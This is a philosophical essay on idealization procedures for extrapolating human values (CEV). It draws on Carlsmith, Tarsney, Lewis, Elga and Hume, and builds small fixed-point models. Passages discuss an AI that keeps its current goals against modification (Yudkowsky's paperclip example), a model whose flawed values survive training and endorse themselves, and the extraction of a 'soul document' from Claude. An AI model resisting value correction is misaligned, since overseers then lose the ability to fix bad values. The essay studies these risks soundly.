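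Carlsmith also asks why attitudes about procedures, or about other attitudes, should have priority. When CEV eliminates Fred's hatred because he wishes to be free of it, most readers approve. But the same rule would remove the compassion of a soldier who pities his prisoners and is ashamed of his pity. If readers are less willing to accept that result, their agreement about Fred probably depends partly on their own view of hatred. Consistency raises a similar problem, because a person may value it along with other things, and a procedure that strictly requires it lets one of her values eliminate several others. Carlsmith thinks there is more to say in favour of consistency, but he doesn't make that case.

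His remaining objection is that if a person's current view settles which procedure is right, that view cannot be wrong. Yet people change their minds about procedures when they see the results. Someone who learns that her favourite way of reflecting would make her abandon a value she cherishes may abandon that way of reflecting instead. Other people favour procedures that would fix a false belief in place early on and prevent them from ever discovering the mistake. Saying that they wouldn't choose such a procedure if they knew more appeals to their idealized views rather than their current ones.

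In 1996 the philosopher Connie Rosati proposed a requirement that allows for some error without going that far. She was defending internalism about a person's good, roughly the view that nothing can be good for someone who would be incapable of caring about it. Her version has two tiers. First, something can be good for a person only if she would care about it, on behalf of her actual self, under certain idealized conditions. Second, she must be able to endorse those conditions from a more ordinary position, which means that in "ordinary optimal conditions" she would care about what her idealized self would want for her. Ordinary optimal conditions are roughly those of a good day, when she is free of emotional distress, thinks calmly and considers the information available to her.

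The potted plant fails this test, because Fred on a good day wouldn't care what message the AI decoded from its leaves. A Fred with a brain the size of a galaxy might fail too. Rosati argues against accounts on which the idealized person knows everything about her options. She might accept an account that required only knowledge the person is capable of having.

Rosati stops the regress at the judgment of an ordinary person who is calm and reasonably informed, and requires no further procedure to approve of those conditions. Fred can be wrong about idealization when he is furious or ill-informed, which partly answers the objection about error, but his calm and informed judgment is final. Carlsmith's question about why calm judgment should count for more than heated judgment still applies, since Fred might say that only anger lets him see clearly what Steve deserves. Even so, this stopping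 point is practical because people can reach it. A designer could explain a proposed procedure to calm, reasonably informed people and ask whether they would care about its results.

Their answers would probably rule out some procedures but leave more than one. For example, on a good day, Fred might care equally about what he would want after ten years at a university and what he would want after ten years in a monastery.

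Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, calls Rosati's requirement the most influential alternative to her own and credits Alexander Sarch with important criticisms of Rosati's arguments. Hawkins would apply an internalist test only to goods that a person already has. She describes Samia, a newspaper writer who gets neither pleasure nor happiness from writing and sees no value in it. It is hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia as she is now. But a good that Samia would have only after a great change in her life need not attract her beforehand. Idealization involves great changes, so on Hawkins's view, the life an educated Fred would choose could be good for Fred even if it doesn't interest him today. That weakens the case for giving his present judgment a veto. It doesn't tell the designer which education to provide, though, and the designer would need to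 be careful with a test that people take only after they have changed, because a sufficiently altered Fred might respond warmly to almost anything.

### What people would think once idealized

If people's present views about procedures may be mistaken, the obvious fix is to use their idealized views instead, but this brings back the circularity that Yudkowsky tried to avoid by working in rounds. A designer can require the procedure to be self-ratifying, but Carlsmith thinks this requirement is so easy to satisfy that meeting it proves little.

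The designer can also add checks. Suppose she defines a person's values as whatever ten copies of that person would want after a thousand years of thought. The copies may not take any step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Nobody has checked the second group, and adding a third group to check it leaves the third unchecked, so wherever the designer stops, one more check might have changed the answer.

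Engineers live with this problem easily enough, because each check tends to find less than the one before. If every check catches nine in ten of the remaining errors, the share left after six checks is

0.1⁶ = 0.000001,

or one in a million. The calculation assumes that there is a fact about what counts as an error, whatever the checkers think. On the view Carlsmith is examining, a step is an error only if the right process of reflection would reject it. Until someone says which process is the right one, there is nothing for the checks to count.

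Carlsmith doesn't think this prevents people from trusting a process that seems better than their own unaided judgment, or from running as much of it as they can. A designer who makes only this modest claim for CEV can stop after six checks because her resources have run out. She then has to treat the output as an estimate of what people really want, and can't claim that it is correct by definition.

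The idealized people may have a similar difficulty. Suppose they believe that pleasure is good if they would think so with full information. Since they already have full information, what they would think depends on what they now decide. Carlsmith concludes that somebody eventually has to choose without trying to match a further standard. In CEV, the people in each round might sincerely say that they want whichever procedure wiser versions of themselves would pick. The AI would make them wiser and get the same answer again, so it would never receive a procedure to replace the first one.

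### Doubt about every rule

A similar regress arises for people who aren't sure which moral theory is true. Suppose Anna must decide whether to keep a promise or break it to help a stranger. She gives 40% probability to a theory on which breaking the promise is seriously wrong, and 30% to each of two theories on which breaking it is slightly better. If she follows her most probable theory, she keeps the promise. If she chooses the option most likely to be right, she breaks it, since the other two theories add up to 60%.

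She could also take account of how much is at stake. Suppose that each theory gives its preferred option a score of 0, that the first theory gives breaking the promise −10, and that the other two give keeping it −1. The expected scores are

keep: 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6
break: 0.4 × (−10) = −4,

so she keeps the promise. Anna may well be unsure which of these rules to use, then unsure how to choose between the rules, and so on upwards.

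Christian Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative Regress*, uses this regress to argue that at least one rule of rational choice applies to people even if they doubt or reject it, a view he calls externalism. On the opposite view, a rule applies to someone only if she has enough confidence in it. If Anna doubts a rule, she can rely on it only if a higher rule takes her doubt into account. But truths about how to choose are hard to establish, so she should have at least a little doubt at every level. She would then never be able to choose rationally, however well she thinks, which Tarsney finds unacceptable.

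The argument concerns agents who can reason without limit and give up nothing by doing so, but who don't automatically know every truth about how to choose. They closely resemble the idealized people in CEV. If Tarsney is right, giving those people more time and computing power would not by itself stop the regress.

Tarsney considers other ways to stop the regress. Philip Trammell proved that under strong assumptions the higher rules eventually agree, but Tarsney points out that several familiar rules violate those assumptions. Andrew Sepielli distinguishes doubt that a person feels from doubt that she merely has. For example, he wouldn't bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he plays a chord without hesitating. Perhaps Anna can act rationally on a rule as long as she isn't consciously doubting it. Sepielli concedes that this explains how people manage to act but doesn't show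 that acting is responsible. Likewise, the fact that a designer has stopped worrying about her procedure doesn't show that using it is responsible.

A shorter argument for externalism doesn't rely on the regress. A general account of rational choice applies to everyone, including people who don't believe it. The only way to avoid this is to hold that people's beliefs about what is rational are always correct, perhaps because believing that something is rational makes it so. Tarsney objects that such beliefs would seem to have no subject matter beyond themselves.

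The rule he exempts from people's beliefs is the enkratic principle, that one should act in line with what one believes one has reason to do. His working version is the last rule Anna tried, which multiplies the probability of each theory by the strength of the reasons it gives. Anna should follow this rule even if she is unsure of it, though her doubts about which moral theory is true still affect what she should do.

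Some philosophers would stop earlier and require Anna to do whatever the true moral theory requires, no matter what she thinks of that theory. Tarsney's main objection is a case from Abelard Podgorski. Someone is equally confident in two theories, and can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Each theory values one outcome at 1 and the other at −2, but they disagree about which is which. By either theory, the gamble is worth

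0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5,

so both favour the safe option. Now add that the gamble will produce the outcome valued by the first theory if that theory is true, and the outcome valued by the second if the second is true. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1. A rule that ignores her uncertainty about morality still forbids it, while the enkratic rule recommends it.

Michael Titelbaum (2015), in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, defends a related claim about belief, that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." His fixed point is a subject on which a rational person cannot hold false beliefs, not a procedure that survives revision. He argues from the principle that it is irrational to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose rationality requires Anna to intend to keep her promise, but also permits her to believe that it forbids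 this intention. If she forms the intention while holding that belief, she violates the principle, and if she doesn't form it, she fails to do what rationality requires. So she cannot hold the false belief without being irrational in some way.

Brian Weatherson's example of Frances seems to show otherwise. Brilliant Kantian professors have convinced Frances that lying is always wrong, and a man with an axe asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks she should lie but should also believe that she shouldn't. Titelbaum replies that if the professors' testimony is good enough to settle what she should believe, it also gives her a reason not to lie. And if rationality requires her to lie, whatever makes that so also counts against the testimony. His thesis covers only what a person could in principle work out by reasoning, so it allows honest mistakes about other things, such as whether the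 man has an axe. But it implies that a person's evidence, taken as a whole, can never mislead her about what rationality requires.

Titelbaum's thesis alone wouldn't stop Tarsney's regress. As Tarsney notes, the thesis rules out false beliefs about rationality but allows some doubt, and a little doubt at every level is enough for the regress to continue.

### Giving CEV a rule that binds regardless

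Tarsney's rule governs how people should act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do. It presupposes that such reasons exist, and it doesn't cover how to idealize anyone. A designer of CEV can still give an answer of the same form by denying premise 4 for one rule and holding that this rule is correct whether or not anyone endorses it, before or after idealization.

Her rule could be that an AI unsure which procedure to use should weigh each one by its probability and by what is at stake. In the earlier example, the infant would become an adult if the AI extrapolated humanity collectively, but a strange super-infant if it extrapolated each person alone. Suppose the AI gives the collective procedure a probability of 60% and the individual one 40%. If each procedure assigns a score of 1 to the future it selects and 0 to the other, growing up wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the designer doubles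 the individual procedure's scores because the infant's own life is at stake, the super-infant wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Tarsney handles the corresponding problem for moral theories by assuming that they all assign values on a shared scale. The designer of CEV would have to construct such a scale and defend it along with the rule.

She would also have to decide whether later rounds may remove the rule. Idealized people might prefer that the AI follow the most probable procedure. If she lets them remove it, the AI will stop following a rule she thinks remains correct. If she protects the rule, she makes an exception to Yudkowsky's clause that the procedure be "interpreted as we wish that interpreted". Externalism doesn't settle this, because a rule can bind people without anyone having the right to enforce it on them.

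Whichever she decides, she cannot defend the rule by saying that people would eventually approve of it, since she holds that it would be correct even if they didn't. She has to argue for it directly, including to people who reject it. Tarsney's regress argument supports the claim that some rule binds regardless of belief, but not the claim that hers is that rule. Tarsney leans towards a different formula from the one he uses in the paper.

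## What self-endorsement can and cannot show

Designers who can't prove that their procedure is correct may still be able to support it by running it and reporting that it is self-ratifying, meaning that the idealized people it produces choose it again. A procedure seems discredited if those people reject it, so it is natural to count their approval in its favour. How much that approval should count depends on which procedures would fail to get it.

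### Four ways to idealize Fred

Suppose the designers have four procedures for working out what Fred would want. As shorthand, a procedure "recommends" whichever procedure its idealized Fred chooses.

| Procedure | What Fred goes through | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ten years of study and open argument with people who disagree with him | P1 |
| P2 | Ten years in a sect that praises members for agreeing with its founder | P2 |
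| P3 | Five years of the same study and argument as in P1 | P1 |
| P4 | A weekend with a reading list | P3 |

P1 and P2 are self-ratifying, while P3 and P4 are not. After a weekend of reading, Fred knows enough to want five years of study, and after five years he knows enough to want ten. The designers would struggle to defend P3 as the final account of what Fred wants, because anyone who trusts his judgment after five years of study also has to trust his judgment that ten would be better.

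The test can't rank P1 against P2 because each has the full support of its own Fred, who can also explain where the other Fred went wrong. The Fred who studied thinks that the sect rewards agreement instead of thought. The Fred in the sect thinks that ten years of argument have turned the other man into a quibbler who can't recognize wisdom. Most readers will side with P1, but that preference comes from a distrust of sects they had before the test.

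Failing the test doesn't make P3 worse than P2 either. Given only those two, most people would rather have the five-year student speak for them than the devotee. P3 fails and P2 passes because only P3's Fred can see what he is missing. A designer who discards every procedure that fails and picks at random from the rest has an even chance of ending up with the sect. She would do better to start with P3 and follow its Fred's advice.

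Counting recommendations is not a reliable way to break the tie, because the count depends on which procedures the designers thought of listing. P1 currently has two recommendations (its own and P3's), and P2 has only its own. If the designers add a three-year and a six-year stay in the sect, and the Fred from each recommends the full ten years, P2 leads by three to two.

### How easily a procedure can pass

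Carlsmith argues that self-ratification is too easy to achieve, because people judge a process that has changed them by the values it gave them. Suppose Fred goes through some procedure and comes out with new values. He can easily endorse the procedure, since it leads people to pursue what he now thinks they should pursue. The same would hold for a great many procedures and values. Someone able to brainwash Fred into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him remember the brainwashing as the day he discovered what matters. Carlsmith concludes that requiring self-ratification leaves the answer wildly indeterminate, and that what passes may have very little to do with what Fred cared about before the procedure.

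The brainwasher may not even need to disguise what he did. Even if the new Fred knows he was brainwashed, he will still say that an AI should use the brainwashing procedure to find out what he wants, because any other procedure might lead to fewer paperclips. He chooses it for its result, whereas the Fred of P1 may choose ten years of argument because he thinks it is a good way to form opinions. The test counts both answers as approval. Designers could ask Fred to judge procedures without telling him where they lead, but that helps only if he can't work it out himself, and an idealized Fred probably can.

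Any procedure that fails, such as the weekend with a reading list, can also be made to pass by adding a final step in which someone persuades Fred that the whole procedure, including this step, is the right one. The longer procedure then ratifies itself, and Fred's other conclusions stay the same. So for almost any account of what Fred wants, some self-ratifying procedure would deliver it.

This problem also arises without brainwashing or any other manipulation. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (last updated in 2016), Yudkowsky considers an AI that can rewrite its own code. Such an AI has a reflectively consistent degree of freedom if it could have any of several properties and would choose to keep whichever one it had. His main example is values. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees the killings and judges them by his current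 values. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would likewise refuse to become one that wants something else. Gandhi's refusal shows that he is against killing, but not that he is right to be, since a murderer could have a reason of the same form for refusing a pill that would turn him into Gandhi.

Yudkowsky uses the idea to distinguish the faults that self-improvement will remove from those it will leave in place. If an AI has trouble with general relativity, loses to humans at poker or crashes when shown a picture of a dolphin, the fault interferes with almost any goal it might have, so a self-improving AI can be expected to fix it without special effort by its designers. But wanting paperclips instead of a flourishing world doesn't interfere with making paperclips, so the AI has no reason to change that goal.

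He thinks some other properties of an AI behave like its values, including its decision rule and its prior, the probabilities it starts from before seeing any evidence. An AI will want its copies to have the same prior it has, or that prior updated on what it has since observed. Suppose its prior leads it to hand over its resources to anyone who promises an astronomically large reward, however far-fetched the promise. That looks like a defect to us, but the AI could become much better at physics and still have it.

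Designers of CEV could sort their possible mistakes in the same way. If the initial dynamic contains a false belief about nutrition, later rounds will probably correct it, but if it gives too little weight to people's compassion, the people it produces may be content with that weight.

Unlike the paperclip AI, people reject some of their own values on reflection because those values conflict with others they hold. Fred, for example, hates Steve but wishes he didn't, so he would gladly take a pill that removed the hatred. The self-endorsement test can therefore rule out some human values, but it cannot rule out a value that conflicts with none of the person's others, or one that conflicted only with values an earlier step removed.

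An agent can also approve of itself without insisting on staying as it is. Arbital's *Reflective stability* illustrates this with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option it expects to be good enough. Suppose its threshold is 70 points, building another satisficer would bring 75, and building a maximizer, which always seeks the highest score, would bring 90. The satisficer approves of building its own kind, so it is reflectively consistent in Arbital's terms. It isn't reflectively stable, because it would also accept building the maximizer. Idealized people might similarly find their own procedure acceptable along with several others. Whether they ratify it would then depend on whether the designers asked them for an acceptable procedure or the best one.

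### Methods that have to recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, the philosopher David Lewis (1971) describes the same difficulty for inductive methods, which are systematic ways of using evidence to determine how strongly to believe things. We would like to use the most accurate method, but to identify it with certainty we would already have to know the facts we want to estimate. The best we can do is choose the method with the highest estimated accuracy, and we need an inductive method to make that estimate. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rate consumer magazines, where a shopper has to choose a magazine before she can look up which one to choose.

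Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. "Immodesty is too easy to come by," he writes, borrowing the example of a fortune-teller who claims to have checked whether her crystal ball is reliable by looking into it and seeing the answer "Yes". But he thinks a lack of immodesty is a serious problem, because someone who trusts a method that rates a rival as more accurate should switch to the rival, and keep switching until they reach an immodest method. Immodesty is therefore necessary for stable trust in a method, but many immodest methods don't deserve trust.

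Lewis also claims that any immodest method deserves more trust than any that isn't. In Fred's case, this would rank the sect above five years of study. His argument doesn't support that much, because it gives someone who trusts P3 a reason to move to P1, which P3 recommends, but no reason to move to P2. In his summary he limits the requirement of immodesty to methods that are adequate in other respects, and the other requirements would presumably have already excluded a sect.

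How far immodesty narrows the choice depends on the competition. Lewis worked this out for a family of methods due to Rudolf Carnap, which differ in how cautiously they learn. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn that may hold k colours. Each method estimates the probability that the next ball is red by adding λ imaginary balls, divided equally among the colours, to the ones actually drawn:

probability of red = (red balls drawn + λ/k) / (balls drawn + λ).

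Suppose balls come in two colours, and a sample contains eight red and two blue. The method with λ = 0 gives an estimate for red of 8/10 = 0.8. The method with λ = 10 adds five imaginary balls of each colour and gives 13/20 = 0.65. A higher λ keeps the estimate closer to one half until the sample is large.

Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error in estimating the proportions of the colours, and proved that for any given sample exactly one value of λ is immodest. Here self-endorsement seems to do all that anyone could ask of it. Stephen Spielman, in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, wrote that the proposal, if correct, would be an important solution to the main unsolved problem of Carnap's programme. Lewis himself thought it couldn't be correct as it stood. When the sample is empty, or all the balls in it have the same colour, the immodest method is λ = 0. After a single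 red ball it gives

(1 + 0) / (1 + 0) = 1,

which amounts to certainty that the next ball will be red. Lewis considered this a clear case of unreason. He kept the requirement of immodesty and proposed to admit more methods to the competition, or to measure accuracy differently.

Self-endorsement singled out one method only after someone had fixed the list of candidates and the measure of success. When the winner was absurd, Lewis relied on his own sense of what is reasonable to revise the list or the measure. Designers of an idealization procedure would have to do the same with less guidance, because they have no agreed measure of error.

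Lewis's magazines reappear in Adam Elga's *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement*. Elga argues for the stronger claim that a fundamental method has to recommend itself or else give inconsistent advice. He reaches this conclusion by considering the conciliatory view of disagreement. On that view, if a friend whose judgment you respect has the same evidence and disagrees with you, you should move at least a little towards her opinion. So if she rejects the conciliatory view itself, the view implies that you should move at least a little away from it.

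To show that this is worse than awkward, Elga imagines that the editors of *Consumer Reports* tell their readers to buy only toaster X, while the editors of a rival magazine, *Smart Shopper*, tell theirs to buy only toaster Y. If the *Consumer Reports* editors also tell their readers to follow *Smart Shopper*, those readers can't follow all the advice in *Consumer Reports*. Elga constructs a parallel case for inductive methods. Methods M and N prescribe different states of belief for someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow, but M also prescribes switching to N after seeing lightning. Someone who follows M and sees both, in that order, has two incompatible instructions.

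Elga concludes that any fundamental policy, rule or method must be dogmatic about its own correctness. This lets him defend a restricted conciliatory view, which recommends compromise on most subjects but not on how to handle disagreement. To answer the worry that this exception is special pleading, he describes a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself first for twenty-eight years running. The editors can reply that they had no choice, because in presenting their advice about toasters as good, they had already denied that contrary advice is better.

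But if the editors have to rate their own magazine first, a shopper learns nothing about the magazine from that rating, because the editors of a careless magazine would have to do the same. Elga defends a fundamental method against the charge that it favours itself arbitrarily, and the same argument removes the main reason to be impressed when the method ranks itself first.

The argument doesn't make P3 incoherent. M conflicts with itself because it prescribes a response to the rainbow and also leaves that response to N. There would be no conflict if M had only prescribed doing whatever N prescribes after lightning. The five-year Fred can likewise ask the designers to use his judgment to choose the next procedure and then to stop using it. A conflict arises only if the designers also treat his opinion of Steve as final, because the ten-year Fred may have a different one. So a procedure in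 CEV needs to endorse itself if the designers mean to stop there, but not if it is only a starting point.

Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, argues that even the unrestricted conciliatory view is coherent. When a respected friend rejects the view, it tells you to stop being confident in it, but not to adopt her view. You can keep compromising while suspending judgment about whether compromise is the right response to disagreement, just as lovers can promote the general happiness by kissing without having any opinion about utilitarianism. Elga had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing in a footnote that as a person's confidence shifts from one method to another, the way she responds to evidence should shift too.

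Littlejohn answers that this principle has two readings. It could mean that a person who loses confidence in her method must change it, or only that she must not keep using a method she has lost confidence in, which she could also manage by not losing confidence. He thinks it may be right to remain conciliatory, however objectionable that seems to oneself or to others.

The idealized people in CEV could be in the position Littlejohn describes, doubting the procedure that produced them without having a better one to suggest. The AI would then have nothing to replace it with, so the procedure would stay in use. Similarly, unanimity remained the rule in the ten-member club although six members wanted to drop it. A fixed point can therefore have little approval. If revision stops, the designers still have to find out whether people are satisfied or have merely failed to agree on an alternative.

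### When approval would be evidence

Suppose the designers think there is an even chance that a procedure is sound, by some standard other than its approval of itself. Let a be the probability that a sound procedure would approve of itself, and b the probability that an unsound one would. Once they learn that it does, the probability that it is sound becomes

a / (a + b).

If a is 0.95 and b is 0.9, the result is about 0.51, so the designers have learned almost nothing. If b is only 0.3, the result is 0.76, which is useful evidence. Carlsmith's argument implies that b is close to a, and Elga's implies that both are 1 for any coherent fundamental method. Defenders of the test have to find a case in which an unsound procedure would probably fail it.

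Like the earlier calculation about repeated checks, the formula needs a standard of soundness that doesn't depend on approval. Someone who thinks only idealized attitudes make things valuable might count a procedure as sound if it respects what Fred cares about now or resembles the ways of thinking he already trusts.

The best case for the test comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), as two later philosophers have read it. Annette Baier, in *A Progress of Sentiments* (1991), reads the whole book as a search for a way of thinking that survives being applied to itself. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), finds in it a test of authority, by which the verdicts of a human faculty have a claim on us if the faculty approves of itself when it examines its own workings. Hume's version is interesting because he thinks one faculty fails the test.

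The faculty that fails is the understanding, when it works alone. Reason requires a careful person to correct each judgment for her record of past mistakes. But the correction is a judgment too, so she has to correct it in turn. If every correction multiplied her confidence by 0.9, ten of them would leave

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

and fifty would leave about 0.005. Hume concluded that the understanding, if it followed its own general rules without help from the rest of human nature, would destroy every belief, including belief in those rules. Many philosophers reject the argument, because someone unsure of an estimate should allow that it may be too low as well as too high. It still gives a clear idea of what failure would be like. The understanding is convicted by rules that it cannot disown.

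The moral sense does better, according to Hume. He thinks moral approval comes largely from sympathy with the people a character trait affects, when we consider the trait from a point of view we can share with others. When we consider sympathy itself from that point of view, we find that it benefits the people around us, and we approve of it. Learning where our moral feelings come from strengthens them.

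The result might have been different. Nietzsche later suspected that Christian morality grew out of the resentment of the weak towards the strong. A Christian who became convinced of this would have to think badly of her morality's origins, because that morality condemns resentment. Her morality would fail the same test, and she could not have known this before looking into the history.

Hume's inquirer differs from the fortune-teller in where she gets her information. The fortune-teller relies on the ball for information about the ball, while Hume's inquirer applies her moral sense to facts about psychology and society that she learned by other means and that could have discredited it. Designers could try something similar with the Fred in the sect by showing him how the founder decides whom to praise and introducing him to an equally happy member of another sect, who acquired the opposite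 beliefs in the same way. If Fred's devotion survives, it counts for a little more than it did before, unless the sect has trained him to expect such meetings and dismiss them. The Fred who studied should meet students from other universities for the same reason.

More than one moral sense can pass even this improved test. Arbital's ancient Greeks, who admired glorious death in battle, might have been proud to learn that their values came from centuries of warfare. Their moral sense would then pass the test, as would Hume's.

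Korsgaard raises a further problem about what the approval covers. She imagines a lawyer who discovers a valid will that leaves a fortune to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. The lawyer may approve of a strong general disposition to respect wills and still see no good in acting on it in this case. Korsgaard argues that reflection has to endorse particular motives and not only general dispositions, which moves her from Hume's view towards Kant's. In CEV, idealized people could similarly endorse a procedure as a whole and be appalled by its answer about infants. If the AI asks them only which procedure to use, their replies will not reveal that objection.

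### Claude and its constitution

On 21 January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for Claude, its family of language models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that the new text was meant to teach the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. Parts of it had already circulated. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that late in 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values, which became known as the "soul document". Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used it in training.

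Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* states that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour and that the company wants Claude to understand and "ideally agree" with the reasoning behind its rules. Although a constitution isn't an idealization procedure, asking Claude whether it approves of this one raises the same question as asking Fred about the sect, because the text helped to form the Claude that answers. Several Claude models contributed to the text. Carlsmith also wrote significant parts of it, and he has argued, as described above, that self-ratification is easy to achieve.

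Anthropic makes a similar point about Claude in the constitution published in January. It acknowledges that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and so does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. It also says that it wants to know where Claude disagrees, and that its decisions could change as a result. In the formula, b is close to a, because training makes approval likely whether the constitution is good or bad. Anthropic would learn more from an objection that training did nothing to encourage. But it trains Claude on a text that invites disagreement, so some of Claude's objections may come from training too.

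Anthropic doesn't rely on Claude's endorsement of its own values for safety. It asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because training is imperfect and could have left a model with bad values that nobody has noticed. The model might endorse those values wholeheartedly, so people need to be able to find and correct them.

In *On the incoherence of pure self-creation*, the philosopher Richard Chappell discusses what Claude wrote when he asked it about the soul document. Claude described a worry that it couldn't tell whether it endorsed its values only because its training was designed to make it do so. Chappell replied with a version of compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine what people do. He thinks an agent is fully autonomous if its values are coherent, it endorses them on reflection, and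 they guide its behaviour in the ways it would like, even if they came from outside. As Galen Strawson argued, nothing can create itself from scratch, and human values come from evolution, culture and luck. Chappell doubts that deliberate design threatens autonomy any more than natural selection does. Claude wrote back that this helped.

This is a plausible answer to whether Claude's values are its own. It leaves open whether those values are good and how much Claude's endorsement of them should reassure anyone else. The Fred in the sect could meet all of Chappell's conditions, but nobody would take that as a recommendation of the sect. Claude's agreement with Chappell can't settle the original worry either, because the same training helped produce that agreement.

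Anthropic has measured how often its models endorse the constitution. It described the experiment in the system card (a published report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, and an explainer also called *Claude's Constitution* summarizes it. The company gave four models the full text and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document, what resonated, what it would change and which provision was weakest.

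| Model | Responses endorsing the constitution |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | All 25, with "yes" in the opening sentence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Consistent endorsement, after discussing tensions in the text |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% (12 of 25) explicitly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% (4 of 25) explicitly |

The outcome isn't automatic, since two of the four models gave an explicit endorsement less than half the time. The figures don't explain why the models differ. Mythos Preview may have understood the document better than Haiku, or its training may have instilled the document more thoroughly. Haiku may also have been more reluctant to give a plain yes to any question of this kind, in which case its 16% isn't a sign of disagreement.

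Twenty-five answers from one model don't amount to 25 opinions. Elga points out that when advisers always think alike, hearing a second one gives you no new information. Repeating the question shows how stable a model's answer is under that wording. It can't correct a bias that all 25 answers share, and a different wording might produce different answers.

The replies about what to change and which provision is weakest are probably more useful to Anthropic than the endorsement rate. If a model points out that two provisions conflict, a person can check by reading them, without having to trust the model's values.

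A more revealing experiment would train otherwise identical models on different constitutions, at least one of them deliberately flawed, and have every model assess all the texts. If each model preferred the text it was trained on, the constitutions would be related as P1 and P2 are, and approval would be little evidence for any of them. If models trained on the flawed text tended to prefer another one, the flawed text would be like P3. An endorsement from a model trained on a different text would then be some evidence in a text's favor, because not every text would have received it.

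## When the starting point decides where revision ends

A university and a sect can each produce a version of Fred who approves of how he was idealized. If the designers let the procedure revise itself, it could settle on either one, and which one may depend on where they began. Small numerical models show what conditions revision must meet for the starting point not to affect the outcome, and what determines the outcome instead.

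### Existence, uniqueness and reachability

A designer who relies on revision to correct her mistakes needs to know whether a fixed point exists, whether there is only one, and whether revision reaches it from her starting point. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others. The club whose older and newer members keep handing each other the vote has no fixed point, while the ten-member club has two.

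A procedure can also have exactly one fixed point and never reach it. Suppose a procedure gives compassion a share x of the weight and self-interest the rest, and the people it produces always want the balance reversed. The next share is then 1 − x. A share of 0.5 would never change, but a procedure that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

For an example with several fixed points, suppose that a very large group of idealized people has to decide whether to extrapolate infants collectively with everyone else or on their own. Let x be the share who favour the collective procedure. In each round, every person consults three others at random and adopts the majority's view. All three favour the collective procedure with probability x³, and exactly two do with probability 3x²(1 − x), so the next share is

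F(x) = x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³.

If the share in favour starts at 0.45, it falls to 0.425, 0.389, 0.336 and on towards 0. If it starts at 0.55, it rises to 0.575, 0.611, 0.664 and on towards 1. Every start below one half is in the basin of 0, and every start above it is in the basin of 1. Everybody in this group is open-minded, since nobody gives special weight to their own opinion, but the starting share still decides the outcome.

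A share of exactly 0.5 is also a fixed point, but no other starting share leads to it. Near 0.5, each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by about 1.5, so a start of 0.501 ends at 1 and a start of 0.499 ends at 0. A proof that some fixed point exists is therefore little help in predicting where revision will end.

Existence is also the easiest of the three to prove. Suppose revision turns one share between 0 and 1 into another, and small changes in the first make only small changes in the second. On a graph of the next share against the current one, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, which is a fixed point. A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to any finite number of shares at once. The theorem does not guarantee a fixed point when the options are separate rules with nothing in between, which is why the club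 of older and newer members can go back and forth forever.

### Contraction

If revision is a contraction, it has a unique fixed point and approaches it from every start. A contraction shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least some fixed proportion in every round. Take the rule

next share = 0.5x + 0.2.

The share goes to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 if it starts at 0, and to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475 if it starts at 1. Each round halves the difference between the two sequences, so after ten rounds it is less than 0.001, and both approach 0.4. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that repeating any contraction leads to the same limit from every starting point, provided that the space of options has no gaps.

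When every starting point leads to the same endpoint, the endpoint depends on the rule instead of the start. A designer accused of smuggling in her views could run the procedure from a thousand different starts and report that they all ended in the same place, but this wouldn't show that the rule was free of her views. If the rule were 0.5x + 0.3, all thousand runs would end at 0.6.

Whether this is a problem depends on where the added number comes from, which we can't tell from the thousand runs. In the formula P(n+1) = E(P(n), h), it might come from h, the facts about people. Perhaps people find that compassion matters to them to a certain degree, whatever procedure they go through. The endpoint would then reflect them, which is the aim of CEV. But the number might also come from E, for instance from the way the runner words its question in each round. The designer would then have fixed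 the endpoint without changing the first procedure.

A test with too few starts can mislead her as well. If she tries F from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, all four runs will end at 0, and she may conclude that the start doesn't matter. She would have to try a start above one half to find out otherwise, and she may not think of one if all the procedures she considers reasonable lie below one half.

Speed matters too, because any real process of revision stops after a limited number of rounds. If each round removes only 1% of the gap between two starts, then after a hundred rounds

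0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37% of it, is still there. The mathematics promises that the starting point will eventually stop mattering, but the AI may have to act well before then.

### Procedures that weigh one another

Designers who can't decide between several procedures could start with all of them. Suppose procedures A, B and C each have some weight, and the idealized people each one produces say how to divide its weight among the three for the next round. Here, a procedure's people "trust" another procedure to the extent that they pass weight to it.

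| Weight held by | Passed to A | Passed to B | Passed to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

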